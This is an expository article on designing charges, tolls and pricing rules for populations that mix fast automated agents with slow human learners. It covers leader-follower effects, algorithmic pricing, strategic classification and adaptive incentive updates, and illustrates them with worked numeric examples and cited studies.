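# Incentive schemes for populations that mix fast AI learners and slow human learners

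## What changes when one incentive applies to both fast and slow learners?

An incentive scheme is a price, fee, tax, reward or rule that someone sets to change what others do, such as a road toll or the commission an online marketplace takes on each sale. The scheme's designer is whoever sets it, such as a regulator, platform, exchange or utility. Some participants have always adjusted sooner than others, but software makes that difference much larger, and it often faces the same scheme as people do. A mixed population is a set of people and automated agents who face the same incentive scheme and affect one another's results.

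In an everyday online marketplace, some sellers type in their prices by hand, while others use a "repricer", a program that changes a seller's price when a competitor's price changes. Both groups pay the same commission and compete for the Buy Box, the spot on the page where many platforms show only the cheapest offer. If a seller sets a price of 20 and a rival's repricer moves to 19.99 overnight, the first seller may have no sales by morning. Such mixtures are common. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 European Commission report that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used pricing software.

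### Reacting fast and learning fast

"Fast" can describe reaction speed, which is how soon a participant acts on new information under its existing way of deciding, or learning speed, which is how soon it changes that way of deciding after the incentives change. A participant can react quickly without learning, as a thermostat does.

Stock exchanges are an extreme case. When a price moves, trading firms race to act on it. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used exchange messages to find that the most common race lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In that time, the firms' computers run procedures that somebody prepared earlier. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, examined some of these procedures in 2022. According to its *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, most of the trading algorithms at the firms it surveyed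 contained machine learning, but used it only to predict a price. Programmers had hard-coded the rules for then buying, selling, cancelling or amending an order. The firms updated their models regularly, and none of them used reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions work best.

Now suppose an exchange starts charging for cancelled orders. Retraining a model to predict prices better won't teach it to avoid the fee. Somebody has to rewrite the part that cancels. (The AFM's sample was not representative of high-frequency trading, and the picture may have shifted since. In AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the regulator allows that firms may use self-learning algorithms for some tasks, while fully autonomous trading by AI agents is still not widespread.)

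Repricers are even simpler. Most are sets of if-then rules, and Hillenbrand and colleagues report that these remain far more common in e-commerce than tools that learn. Suppose a seller's product costs 17 and the platform keeps 15% of the sale price. The seller breaks even at 20 and sets that as the repricer's floor. If the platform raises its commission to 20%, the floor should rise to 21.25. Until the owner notices and changes it, the repricer will keep quickly matching competitors' prices down to 20, and the seller will lose 1 on every sale at that price. The repricer reacts to competitors at machine speed, but it adapts to the new commission only as fast as its owner does.

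*Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) combines both speeds in one model. Each seller uses a pricing algorithm, which is a fixed function from the competitor's price to the seller's own price. Prices update once per short interval Δt, while chances to replace the algorithm arrive at random at an average rate μ. The model assumes that μ times Δt is tiny, so prices update many times between these chances. For example, if prices update every minute and a seller revisits its algorithm once a month, the same algorithm sets about 43,000 prices in between.

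Neither fast nor slow learning guarantees a good choice. A household might change its heating habits only once in a year and get them right. In contrast, GPT agents in a road-choice game from *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) could stay on a road that took 95.2 minutes when an agent that switched by itself would have cut its trip to 26.4 minutes.

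### Where adjustment might end

Economists usually describe the end of adjustment as a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can do better by changing only its own action. The concept doesn't specify how long adjustment takes, and it may allow more than one outcome. In an experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, each participant built a pricing algorithm from a starting price, a rule for when the seller holds the Buy Box and a rule for when it doesn't. Two such algorithms then competed for 50 periods, and participants couldn't revise them during that time. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10 and costs were zero. The researchers computed how all 67,068 distinct algorithms would do against one another and found that every constant price in that range could be sustained as an equilibrium. A designer could therefore be certain that such a market will settle without knowing what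 price buyers will pay.

A leader-follower outcome, also called a Stackelberg equilibrium, results when one side chooses an action knowing that the other will respond to it. In a Nash equilibrium, each side takes the other's action as given. A leader instead works out the best reply to each of its options and picks the option that leaves it best off after that reply. One type of simulated person in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) decides this way, using a fixed payoff table, alongside AI agents and other simulated people who learn from experience.

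In pricing, the slower party can lead. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, summarises a study of allergy-drug prices at five US online retailers. Each firm updated prices at its own regular interval, and the faster firms reacted quickly to the slower ones and had consistently lower prices. In the accompanying model, a slow firm leads because it cannot soon change its price, which makes that price a short-term commitment, and prices end up above the competitive level.

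### A charge, two groups and 229 days

In this example with invented numbers, every user consumes 100 units a day. A designer introduces a charge of 1 per unit, which makes each user's best consumption 60 units a day. Half the users are automated and half are people. Automated users close half of their remaining gap to 60 each day, and people close 1% of theirs.

Tomorrow's consumption is (1 − a) times today's plus a times 60, with a = 0.5 for automated users and a = 0.01 for people. After t days, the remaining gap between consumption and 60 is 40 × (1 − a)^t. Many learning algorithms update in the same way, with weight a on new experience and 1 − a on the old estimate.

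| Days after the charge starts | Automated users | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 60.3 | 97.3 | 78.8 |
| 14 | 60.0 | 94.7 | 77.4 |
| 30 | 60.0 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| 90 | 60.0 | 76.2 | 68.1 |
| 229 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

Automated users close 90% of the gap in under four days, while people take about 229 days. The example assumes that the automated users learn; a fixed program that nobody edits would stay at 100 permanently. It also makes the generous assumption that both groups end up at the same point. Even under these assumptions, three problems arise.

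**The designer misreads the pooled response.** The pooled response is the average change in behaviour across people and automated agents together. It is 21.2 units in the first week and only another 1.4 in the second. A designer looking at those figures would conclude that the adjustment was nearly over and that a charge of 1 cuts consumption by about 22. The eventual cut is 40. A designer who wanted a cut of 40 might then raise the charge in proportion, to about 1.8. If consumption keeps falling by 40 for each unit of charge, both groups will eventually drop to about 28, far below what the designer intended.

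After a week, the average cut is 36.0 if 90% of users are automated and 6.4 if 10% are. The final cut is 40 in both cases, so the first week's figure mostly reflects the share of automated users.

This matters for newer schemes that learn from responses as they go. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies a designer, such as an insurer offering a client discounts, who first estimates which payments will change the other party's behaviour and then uses them to do so. Both sides learn over time, and good long-run results are guaranteed only under certain conditions on how well they learn. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), a planner infers unknown preferences from noisy responses while adjusting the incentive. The paper gives humans and AI agents as examples of the decision makers the planner may face. In the example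 above, a week of estimation would measure the automated users' response almost exactly, but only about 7% of the people's response.

**Slow users bear the transition cost.** Transition cost is what a participant loses after an incentive changes and before it has fully adjusted. A person still consuming 97.3 units after a week pays the charge on 37.3 units that are worth less to them than the charge.

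Suppose that the value of an extra unit, minus its ordinary price, falls linearly from 1 at a consumption of 60 to 0 at 100. A user who is g units above 60 then loses g²/80 that day, which is 20 on the day the charge starts. Over the whole adjustment, the loss totals about 27 for an automated user and about 1,005 for a person. A fully adjusted user pays 60 a day in charges, so the person's loss equals nearly 17 days of charges. These totals exclude the cost of buying and running the software, and the person's loss would be smaller if people sped up once they saw their bills. The ratio between the two losses, close to forty to one, comes entirely from the assumed learning speeds.

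**Each group's behaviour changes the charge the other faces.** So far the charge has stayed at 1 whatever anyone does, but many real incentives change with total use, as congestion does. Suppose instead that the charge equals average consumption divided by 60, so that it is still 1 once everybody consumes 60, and that no user is large enough to shift it alone. On the first day the charge is 1.67. Automated users cut their consumption to about 50 before people have changed much, which lowers the charge to 1.25. This cut is larger than the one they will eventually settle on, and it weakens people's incentive to cut back. As people slowly reduce their consumption, the automated users return to 60.

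Splitting the data by group would only partly correct the misread average, because the automated users' early figure of 50 is also wrong. It reflects conditions before people have adjusted.

Either group can influence the other. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, one seller's best price rises with the other's, so if a new rule gave all sellers reason to charge more, quick sellers would not raise their prices fully until slow sellers had raised theirs. Sometimes fast learners learn from the slow group's habits. The AFM describes how a pension fund or other large investor leaves a pattern in the market by buying steadily over hours. An adaptive algorithm may learn to buy first and push up the price the investor pays. The regulator presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens.

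### Why old behaviour is a poor guide to a new rule

A designer who wants to avoid the long wait may not be able to predict the response to a new charge from records of how people and programs responded to earlier ones. The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known objection to such predictions, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that forecasting models of the economy summarise how people decide, and that the best way to decide depends on the policy people live under. A new policy therefore changes the behaviour that the model took as fixed, so good forecasts under the old policy are no evidence that the model will forecast well under the new one.

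One of his examples is a temporary surcharge on income tax. A model fitted mostly to lasting changes in income would predict a matching cut in spending. Households that know the surcharge will end have less reason to cut back, so they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

This mistake comes from relying on data collected under the old policy, so waiting longer to collect them would not have helped. Misreading the pooled response is a different mistake, in which the designer looks at the new policy too early. In the worked example, the cut of 40 and the learning speeds of 50% and 1% all apply to a fixed charge. If the designer changes the charge every week, automated users might anticipate the changes and people might stop bothering to respond. *LLM Economist* (2025) reports the same difficulty in a simulated economy of language-model agents. Changing the tax rates also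 changes how strongly the agents respond to tax, so the best rate has to be recalculated.

Lucas thought that most adaptation is slow, so short-term forecasts are often accurate. He still rejected relying on that slowness, since some responses are immediate and the slow ones matter too. A mixed population plausibly contains both kinds. He advised making policy through rules that are announced and understood, because otherwise an outsider can't hope to predict the response. That seems right for households, which can read a notice. But an announcement won't affect the seller with the outdated price floor until somebody changes the repricer's settings.

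## Does the faster learner come out ahead?

Fast learners usually do better while everyone is still adjusting, as in the example with the fixed charge. Both groups in that example still ended up at the same point, because nobody's behaviour affected anyone else's charge. When each group's result depends on what the other does, learning speed can also change where the groups end up, sometimes in the slow learners' favour.

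### Leading by being slow

Suppose one seller revises its price every Monday, and a rival's program responds to any change within minutes. If the slow seller raises its price, the program has finished responding by lunchtime, so nearly all of the week's sales happen after that. The slow seller therefore learns what the higher price earns once the rival has reacted, which is the information a leader needs in a leader-follower game. It never learns what that price would have earned against the rival's old price.

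Write C(s, f) for the slow side's cost when it takes action s and the fast side takes action f, and R(s) for the fast side's best reply to s. If f stayed put, a small change in s would change the cost at the rate ∂C/∂s, the partial derivative. If the fast side always replies before the slow side takes stock, the slow side experiences the total derivative:

dC/ds = ∂C/∂s + ∂C/∂f × R′(s)

The added term is how much a change in the fast side's action affects the slow side, multiplied by how far the fast side moves for each unit the slow side moves. At a Nash equilibrium, ∂C/∂s is zero but the added term usually isn't, so a slow side that responds to the whole expression moves away from the equilibrium. It stops where the two terms sum to zero, which is the leader-follower outcome with the slow side as leader.

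If the game has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium and the fast side has a single best reply to each move, the leader does at least as well as it would at that equilibrium, because it can always play its Nash action. The derivative doesn't determine whether the fast side gains or loses, and the results are opposite in two small games.

In the price game, each of two sellers has zero costs and faces a demand of 1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price. A seller's best price is 0.5 plus a quarter of the rival's price. If both choose simultaneously, both charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. If one seller is slow and raises its price, the fast seller raises its own by a quarter as much, which sends some customers back to the slow seller. With this reply included, a slow seller charging p earns p × (1.25 − 0.875p), which is highest at p = 0.714. The fast seller then charges 0.679.

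In the quantity game, the sellers choose how much to produce, and the market price is 1 − total output. Costs are again zero. Each seller's best output is (1 − the other's output)/2, so each produces 0.333 when they choose simultaneously. A slow seller finds that for every extra unit it produces, the fast seller produces half a unit less. The slow seller's profit from producing q is therefore q × (1 − q)/2, so it produces 0.5 and the fast seller produces 0.25.

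| Game | Slow side's profit | Fast side's profit | Price buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, simultaneous | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| Prices, slow side leads | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.714 (slow), 0.679 (fast) |
| Quantities, simultaneous | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Quantities, slow side leads | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.250 |

Whether the faster learner comes out ahead depends on whether sellers compete on price or quantity. In the price game, the slow seller raises its price, which sends customers to the fast seller. Both sellers gain, the fast one about eight times as much as the slow one, and buyers are worse off. In the quantity game, the slow seller raises its output, which takes customers from the fast seller and nearly halves its profit, while buyers benefit. A seller would therefore rather be the fast learner in the price game and the slow learner in the quantity game.

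### Five retailers at different speeds

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019), the study of allergy-drug prices mentioned earlier, adds speed to a price game of this kind. The fast sellers in its model are pricing programs that follow rules and don't need to learn. The model divides the slow seller's week into the time before the rival can respond and the time after. If buyers arrive evenly and the rival updates n times as often, the second part is (n − 1)/n of the week. The more often the rival updates, the more the slow seller behaves like a leader.

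In their example, demand is 1 − own price + rival's price. If both sellers set prices simultaneously, each charges 1 and earns a profit of 1. If one seller updates twice as often, the slow seller charges 1.2 and earns 1.08, while the fast one charges 1.1 and earns 1.21. If the fast seller reacts instantly, the slow seller charges 1.5 and earns 1.125, while the fast one charges 1.25 and earns 1.5625. So even a fairly small difference in speed has a sizeable effect.

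This also means that neither seller wants to match the other's speed. Two slow sellers earn 1 each, and so do two fast ones. If both are slow, one would pay up to 21% of its profit to speed up. If both update twice as often, one would pay up to 8% to slow down, even though its rival would gain more from the change. So unless a rule limits how often sellers may change their prices, a slow seller may stay slow on purpose, and a designer shouldn't assume that it just hasn't bought the software yet.

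The data are the five retailers' hourly prices between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early on Sundays. When one of the Sunday retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest retailers changed their own prices for it 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next 72 hours. For identical products, the Sunday retailers charged 28% and 33% more than the fastest retailer, and the daily one charged about 10% more.

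The model predicts this price gap, but speed may not be the only cause. A retailer whose customers rarely compare prices can charge more and also has less reason to update often. Brown and MacKay tested whether shipping and distribution costs explained the gap and found that they mostly didn't, but acknowledged that the retailers' customers might differ. To isolate the effect of speed, they fitted the model to the market and then recalculated prices as if all retailers set them simultaneously. By that estimate, the differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lower consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 4%. The calculation assumes the leadership mechanism, so it estimates how big the effect would be but can't confirm that the mechanism is at work.

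### People against a program at five speeds

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary people, who don't have analysts as retailers do, also end up leading when they can't see the other side's action and don't know that they are in a game. The researchers recruited 30 people online for each version of the game. Participants moved a cursor to keep a circle as small as possible. The circle's size was their cost, which depended on the cursor's position and an AI agent's hidden action.

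The agent was a simple program that used gradient descent, shifting its action at every step in the direction that lowered its own cost. The researchers tested it at five adaptation rates. At 0 it never moved from its Nash action, at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 it moved gradually, and at 1 it jumped straight to its best reply. Each trial lasted 25 seconds, and the researchers looked at where people had settled in the last five seconds.

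In the main version, the cursor was at −0.25 on both axes at the Nash equilibrium and at +0.25 in the outcome with the person as leader. People typically ended near the Nash position when the agent's learning rate was 0.001, near zero when it was 0.01, and near the human-led position when it was 0.1. Their costs fell as the agent sped up. By the published formula, a person's cost is about 0.20 at the Nash equilibrium and −0.06 at the human-led outcome. The agent's cost is the same at both, so moving from the first to the second helps the slow learner without hurting the fast one. The agent did best at the middle rate, but only because people then stayed near zero, which happened to be the agent's ideal point, so middling speeds probably have no such advantage in general.

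*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports the same shift in an earlier experiment with 20 people and seven rates. The experiment used a simpler game in which each side chose one number.

Isa and colleagues point out that if the person had also used plain gradient descent, changing the agent's learning rate would not have moved the end point. Gradient descent treats the agent's current action as fixed and follows ∂C/∂s, which is zero at the Nash equilibrium however fast the agent is. People seem to have used a cruder method that worked better, moving the cursor and watching what happened to the circle. A fast agent had already replied by then, so they were measuring the total derivative without knowing it. The researchers reproduced the shift with a simulated person who tries a small step in each direction, lets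 the agent take ten steps in reply, and compares the two costs.

A second display gave people more information. Instead of a circle, they saw a 7 × 7 grid of shaded dots around the cursor, showing their cost at nearby positions if the agent kept its current action. In effect, the grid showed the partial derivative of their cost, which is misleading with a fast agent because the agent moves as soon as the person does. People's positions shifted back towards the Nash equilibrium compared with the plain circle. A faster agent still drew them towards the leader's position, but at the middle rate their cost rose, whereas it had fallen with the circle.

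A dashboard that shows a seller what it would sell at each price if rivals kept their prices fixed has the same flaw and might have the same effect, though this is a guess based on a cursor game. The experiment shows that people can find the leader's position within 25 seconds with constant feedback, but households that get a bill once a month have a much harder time finding it.

### When a platform retrains faster than people adapt

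In many incentive schemes, the designer is the faster side. A lender may score applicants with a predictive model, for example, and applicants may open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Researchers call this strategic classification, and they have usually assumed that the model's owner leads and people respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that the order depends on who updates more often. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week. The clicks a spammer gets that week depend on the retrained filter, so the spammer effectively moves first and the filter, a faster learning system, responds.

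Both sides may prefer this. In a single-score version of one of the paper's examples, a lender predicts creditworthiness by multiplying an applicant's score by a weight. With honest scores, which average zero and have a variance of 1, the right weight is 1. Applicants can inflate their scores by up to 2 points. If all of them inflate by m, the best weight falls to 1/(1 + m²), and inflation adds m/(1 + m²) to the average prediction.

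A slow lender leads, and it knows that applicants will inflate by the full 2 points against any fixed positive weight. It therefore sets the weight at 0.2, and applicants gain 0.4. With a fast lender, the applicants lead, and they learn that inflating by 2 makes the lender discount the score. Inflating by 1 keeps the weight at 0.5 and gains them 0.5. The lender also does better, because its average loss, excluding pure chance, falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If applicants can't inflate by more than 1 point, it makes no difference who leads.

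The example relies on the simplification that the lender's formula has no constant term and so can't subtract the inflation that everybody has in common. Zrnic and colleagues also study logistic regression, a standard way of sorting cases into two groups, when only the people with the unfavourable label manipulate their data. They prove that here, too, neither side does worse when those people lead, and that in some settings both do strictly better.

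A bigger difficulty is that the model treats all the applicants as one actor. In a large population, one applicant's score barely affects the lender's retrained model, so each has a reason to inflate their score by the full 2 points whatever the others do. If they all do so, the weight drops back to 0.2 and they gain nothing from the lender's speed. People sometimes avoid this by coordinating. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited until the pricing algorithm reacted to the apparent shortage, and came back for the higher fares.

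Most people who face a toll or an electricity tariff can't organise like that. In the previous section's example of a charge that rises with average consumption, no user was large enough to shift the charge alone, so none could lead. This is probably the main reason not to expect slow users of a mass incentive scheme to have a leader's advantage, although a large retailer can lead.

The guarantees also concern the very long run and assume a wide gap in speed. In the simulations, the fast side made 100 or 200 updates for each update by the slow side, and the slow side updated 50,000 times, which would take a spammer who rewrites weekly about 960 years.

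### The Red King

Slowness can also be an advantage in evolution, for a different reason. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann found that in mutualisms, relationships that benefit both species, the slower-evolving partner can get the larger share. The outcome depends on which population gives way first, not on either one learning how the other will respond. The name contrasts with the Red Queen effect, biologists' long-held idea that coevolving species need to evolve quickly to keep up with each other.

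*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) models the interaction as a game in which each side either insists on its preferred arrangement or concedes. If only one side insists, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing, and if both concede, each gets k.

If half of each population insists at first, insisting pays 1 on average and conceding pays (k + 1)/2, where k is the payoff when both sides concede. If k is 1.5, conceding pays 1.25, so both populations begin to concede, the fast one sooner. The slow population then meets mostly conceders, against whom insisting pays 2 and conceding only 1.5, so it switches to insisting and ends up with the higher payoff. If k is 0.5, conceding pays only 0.75, so both populations begin to insist. The fast one again shifts sooner, and the slow one has to concede. Whether slowness helps or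 hurts therefore depends here on k.

Even that holds only for the short run. Veller and colleagues find that when mutations are rare and k is large, a population that evolves faster because natural selection acts on it more strongly does worse at first but comes out ahead in the long run. When k is small, it does better at first but falls behind later. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, show that faster evolution may win in groups even where slower evolution wins between two players. In a model by Gao, Li and Wang (2015), from *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, rewards for cooperation or unequal payoffs can also switch the advantage from one side to the other.

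Some researchers have applied the idea to people. Members of a minority meet members of the majority more often than the reverse, so they learn faster how to deal with them, and the faster learner may settle for less. Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin ran 14 trials with a total of 112 participants, and people in the minority groups ended up with fewer resources. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) applies the same logic to authorship. In its model, senior researchers who expect to contribute more also have more to lose if a collaboration fails, so they adapt faster and accept a convention under which they may lose first authorship. Whether fast software would settle for less for similar reasons depends on what its owner has told it to maximise.

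Where one side's gain is the other's loss, a slow side cannot win a larger share by holding out. Veller and colleagues find that faster evolution helps in such contests. Similarly, Zrnic and colleagues point out that following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game; in rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who has to show their hand first loses every round.

### A fast program with a slow owner

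In the leadership results above, the fast side makes its best reply to the slow side's move. The owner of a fast program can do better by choosing a different reply and then leaving the program alone. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a seller whose program reacts quickly but whose owner rarely revises its rule. The rival changes its price less often and cares only about its current profit. Demand for each seller is 1 − 0.75 × own price + 0.5 × rival's price, and costs are zero.

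| What the program's owner has | Owner's price | Rival's price | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A lasting rule, no extra speed | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Instant reactions, no lasting rule | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Instant reactions and a lasting rule | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |

The owner would be the leader if it had only a lasting rule and the follower if it had only speed, but having both lets it pressure the rival into charging a high price. Its program charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and at any other price it switches to its ordinary best reply, which undercuts the rival. The rival earns about 0.76 by going along and can earn no more by deviating. The owner earns more than 1, the profit each seller would make if they colluded and both charged 2, without any agreement. Buyers pay about twice the competitive price.

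This works only because the owner doesn't change the rule. Against a rival charging 2.15, the program could drop its price to 1.38 and earn about 1.43 until the rival reacted. An owner who revised the rule often would keep making such cuts, and the rival would have no reason to keep its price high. The slow learner still leads here, but it is now the owner of the fastest program in the market. Being slow helps only if the rule is a good one to keep, unlike the outdated price floor in the repricer example.

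Brown and MacKay show that the program's owner can push up a rival's price even if the rival doesn't understand what is going on. Suppose the rival ignores competitors and just nudges its price in whichever direction last raised its profit. The owner sets the program to charge a fixed fraction of the rival's price. Whenever the rival cuts its price, the program cuts too, so the rival gains few customers and concludes that cutting doesn't raise its profit. If the program reacts instantly, the rival's price climbs to 1.73. In a revised version of the paper, Brown and MacKay report simulations in which a learning rival quickly ends up at the coercive outcome. These results are about model sellers and don't establish how many real sellers use such rules.

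There is some evidence that the method works on people. Chasnov and colleagues ran another version of their experiment in which the program's action was a multiple of the person's, fixed within each trial. The program tried slightly different multiples in pairs of trials, then shifted towards the one that gave it the lower cost. Over repeated rounds with 20 new participants, the outcome moved from the human-led position to the program's own ideal point, and people's costs went up. People still chose well given the multiple they faced, but the program had changed that multiple without estimating what they wanted.

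## How often should the designer change the incentive?

In adaptive incentive design, the designer sets a charge or payment, watches how participants behave, and updates it repeatedly while they are still adjusting. The designer is therefore a learner too, and most of the mathematical guarantees assume that it learns more slowly than everyone else. In a mixed population, this could mean waiting most of a year for the human participants to adjust, so the designer may be tempted to wait only for the automated users.

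### A correction after seven days

In the first section's example, each unit of charge eventually cuts daily consumption by 40. Each day, automated users (learning systems) close half of the remaining gap to their eventual consumption, and people close 1% of theirs. Suppose the designer wants average consumption to be 60 and introduces a charge of 1. After seven days, the average is 78.8. The charge appears to cut consumption by only 21.2 per unit, so the designer raises it to 40/21.2, or about 1.89.

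A week later, automated users are at 24.8 and people are at 92.3, but the average of 58.6 looks about right. Automated users forgo units worth up to 1.88 each to them after the ordinary price, while people still consume units worth as little as 0.19. If the designer is satisfied with the average and leaves the charge alone, both groups will drift to about 24.5.

If the designer instead repeats the same calculation every week, the charge comes back down:

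| Day | New charge | Automated users | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 1.89 | 60.3 | 97.3 | 78.8 |
| 14 | 1.82 | 24.8 | 92.3 | 58.6 |
| 28 | 1.62 | 31.4 | 84.1 | 57.7 |
| 91 | 1.17 | 52.0 | 66.1 | 59.1 |

From day 14 the average stays within 3 units of the target, and the charge eventually returns to 1, although automated users do most of the cutting for months. So a designer who keeps checking can recover from the early mistake, and the main danger is stopping when the average first looks right.

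### Charging for harm instead of guessing the response

The charge of 1.89 came from a wrong guess about how strongly users respond. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, avoid this guess. Their designer works out each participant's externality, which is the part of the cost of its action that it doesn't bear itself:

e_i(x) = ∂Φ/∂x_i − ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i

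Here x lists everyone's actions, Φ is the total cost that the designer wants to minimise, and ℓ_i is participant i's own cost before any charge. The externality is the gap between the designer's marginal cost and the participant's. In each round k, both sides then update:

x_{k+1} = (1 − γ_k) x_k + γ_k f(x_k, p_k)

p_{k+1} = (1 − β_k) p_k + β_k e(x_k)

The function f gives the actions the participants' learning rule suggests under the current charges p. The step sizes γ_k and β_k, both between 0 and 1, set how far the participants and the designer, respectively, move in round k.

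If both updates reach a fixed point, each charge equals the participant's externality. A participant's marginal cost plus its charge then equals the marginal cost to society, so what is best for each participant is also best overall. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that exactly one such point exists if the social cost is strictly convex and each set of charges leads to a single Nash equilibrium that varies smoothly with the charges.

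In the example, suppose an extra unit does more harm when total use is high, with the harm equal to average consumption divided by 60. After the first week the externality is 78.8/60, or 1.31. A designer who moved the charge all the way to 1.31 would still overshoot, but by much less than with a charge of 1.89, and the charge would fall again as people cut back. Here the designer doesn't need to know how much anyone values the units. In other settings the designer may need to know each participant's own marginal cost at the current actions, which is often hard to find out.

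The externality update also works when participants don't react to small changes in the incentive. Suppose one unit of traffic can use either of two identical roads, and the travel time on each equals the traffic on it. If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, everybody takes the road with the lower toll, and a slight change in either toll affects nobody. A designer who relies on drivers' reactions to slight changes would therefore see no reason to adjust the tolls. Under the externality update, the toll on the empty road falls towards 0 and the toll on the full road rises towards 1, until drivers begin to switch. Both tolls end at 0.5, with traffic evenly split.

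For the system to reach its resting point, participants must settle at the Nash equilibrium whenever the charges stay fixed. The charges must also approach the right values when participants have fully responded, and neither actions nor charges may grow without limit. The ratio β_k/γ_k must shrink to zero, so that the designer adjusts ever more slowly relative to participants. With γ_k = k^(−0.6) and β_k = 1/k, for example, the ratio is 0.40 after 10 rounds and 0.06 after 1,000. Maheshwari and colleagues verify the conditions for a class of network games from any starting point, but for road tolls only from starting points near the resting point.

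All participants in the model share one step size. But if people always move a fiftieth as far as automated users, f can include that difference, and the result still holds as long as the two groups settle under fixed charges. Unequal speeds can make it harder to prove that they settle. *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) studies two players with opposed interests who learn at different rates. They converge in ordinary repeated games. If their actions also change the conditions they face later, the proof requires them to discount the future, and more heavily the further apart their rates are.

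### A designer between the two speeds

The table compares three designers. The first is slower than all the users, and the second is slower than the automated users but faster than people. Both start from a charge of zero and follow the externality update in the example. Each day, the first closes 0.1% of the gap between the charge and the current externality, and the second closes 10%. The third already knows the right charge and sets it to 1 from the start. The last column gives society's total loss per user compared with everybody consuming 60 from the first day.

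| Designer | Charge first reaches 0.9 | Highest charge | Lowest automated consumption | Total loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than everyone | after about 3.6 years | 1.00 | 60 | about 11,000 |
| Between the two groups | day 9 | 1.19 | 52 | about 700 |
| Knows the answer | day 0 | 1.00 | 60 | about 700 |

All three designers end with a charge of 1 and everybody at 60, so here the designer's speed affects only how they get there. The middle-speed designer does about as well as the one who knew the correct charge in advance. Its charge rises above 1 while people are still consuming too much, so automated users cut their consumption further when each unit does the most harm. This improves the total, but automated users pay a higher charge because people are slow to adjust.

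These calculations are for one example. The theorem by Maheshwari and colleagues covers a designer who becomes slower than everyone, but not one whose speed is between those of the automated users and the people. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021), a mathematical paper that isn't about incentives, gives general conditions for systems with three nested speeds. The fastest part must settle for any fixed values of the other two. Once it has, the middle part must settle for any fixed value of the slowest, and then the slowest must settle too. The example has this structure. For a charge p, automated users settle at 100 − 40p. If people are at h, the charge then settles at (100 + h)/160, and people who face that charge drift to 60. A designer with a different game would have to check each stage again.

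Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) find a similar trade-off in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*. Their designer raises a participant's charge when a little more of its action would add to the social cost, and lowers the charge when a little more would reduce that cost. The designer doesn't need to know private costs, and they prove that this method reaches the social optimum if the designer becomes ever slower relative to the participants. In their two-player simulation, the incentive was biased when the designer's speed was too close to the participants', but making the designer too slow reduced progress in the time available. Similarly, in the simulated economy of *LLM Economist*, tax years of 5 or 10 steps left welfare below 65% of the best level, and lengthening them beyond 128 steps did not raise it further.

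The designer's speed can also change where the system settles. Suppose the slow half of consumption in the example belongs to one buyer, which is large enough to move the charge. If the designer is faster than this buyer, the buyer can learn that cutting its use lowers the charge. The buyer's best level of use is then 50 instead of 60, the charge settles at 0.94, and automated users rise to 62.5. The buyer's cost falls from 80 to 78.1 per user, while the total cost to society rises by about 1.6%. If the designer were slower, the charge would hardly move while the buyer experimented, and the buyer would stay at 60.

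The buyer now leads, as the applicants did when they faced a fast lender in the previous section. But Zrnic and colleagues prove their result for a single group of participants facing the designer, so the version with a second, faster group is only an illustration.

### Estimating what participants want

In *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018), the planner also estimates each participant's "type", the unknown numbers in its cost function. In every round the planner issues incentives, compares the responses with its predictions, and corrects its estimates. It then picks incentives that would produce the response it wants if the new estimates were right. The planner has to know the mathematical form of the costs, and the responses have to vary enough to tell different types apart. When both conditions hold and there is no noise, the estimates can approach the true types exponentially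 fast.

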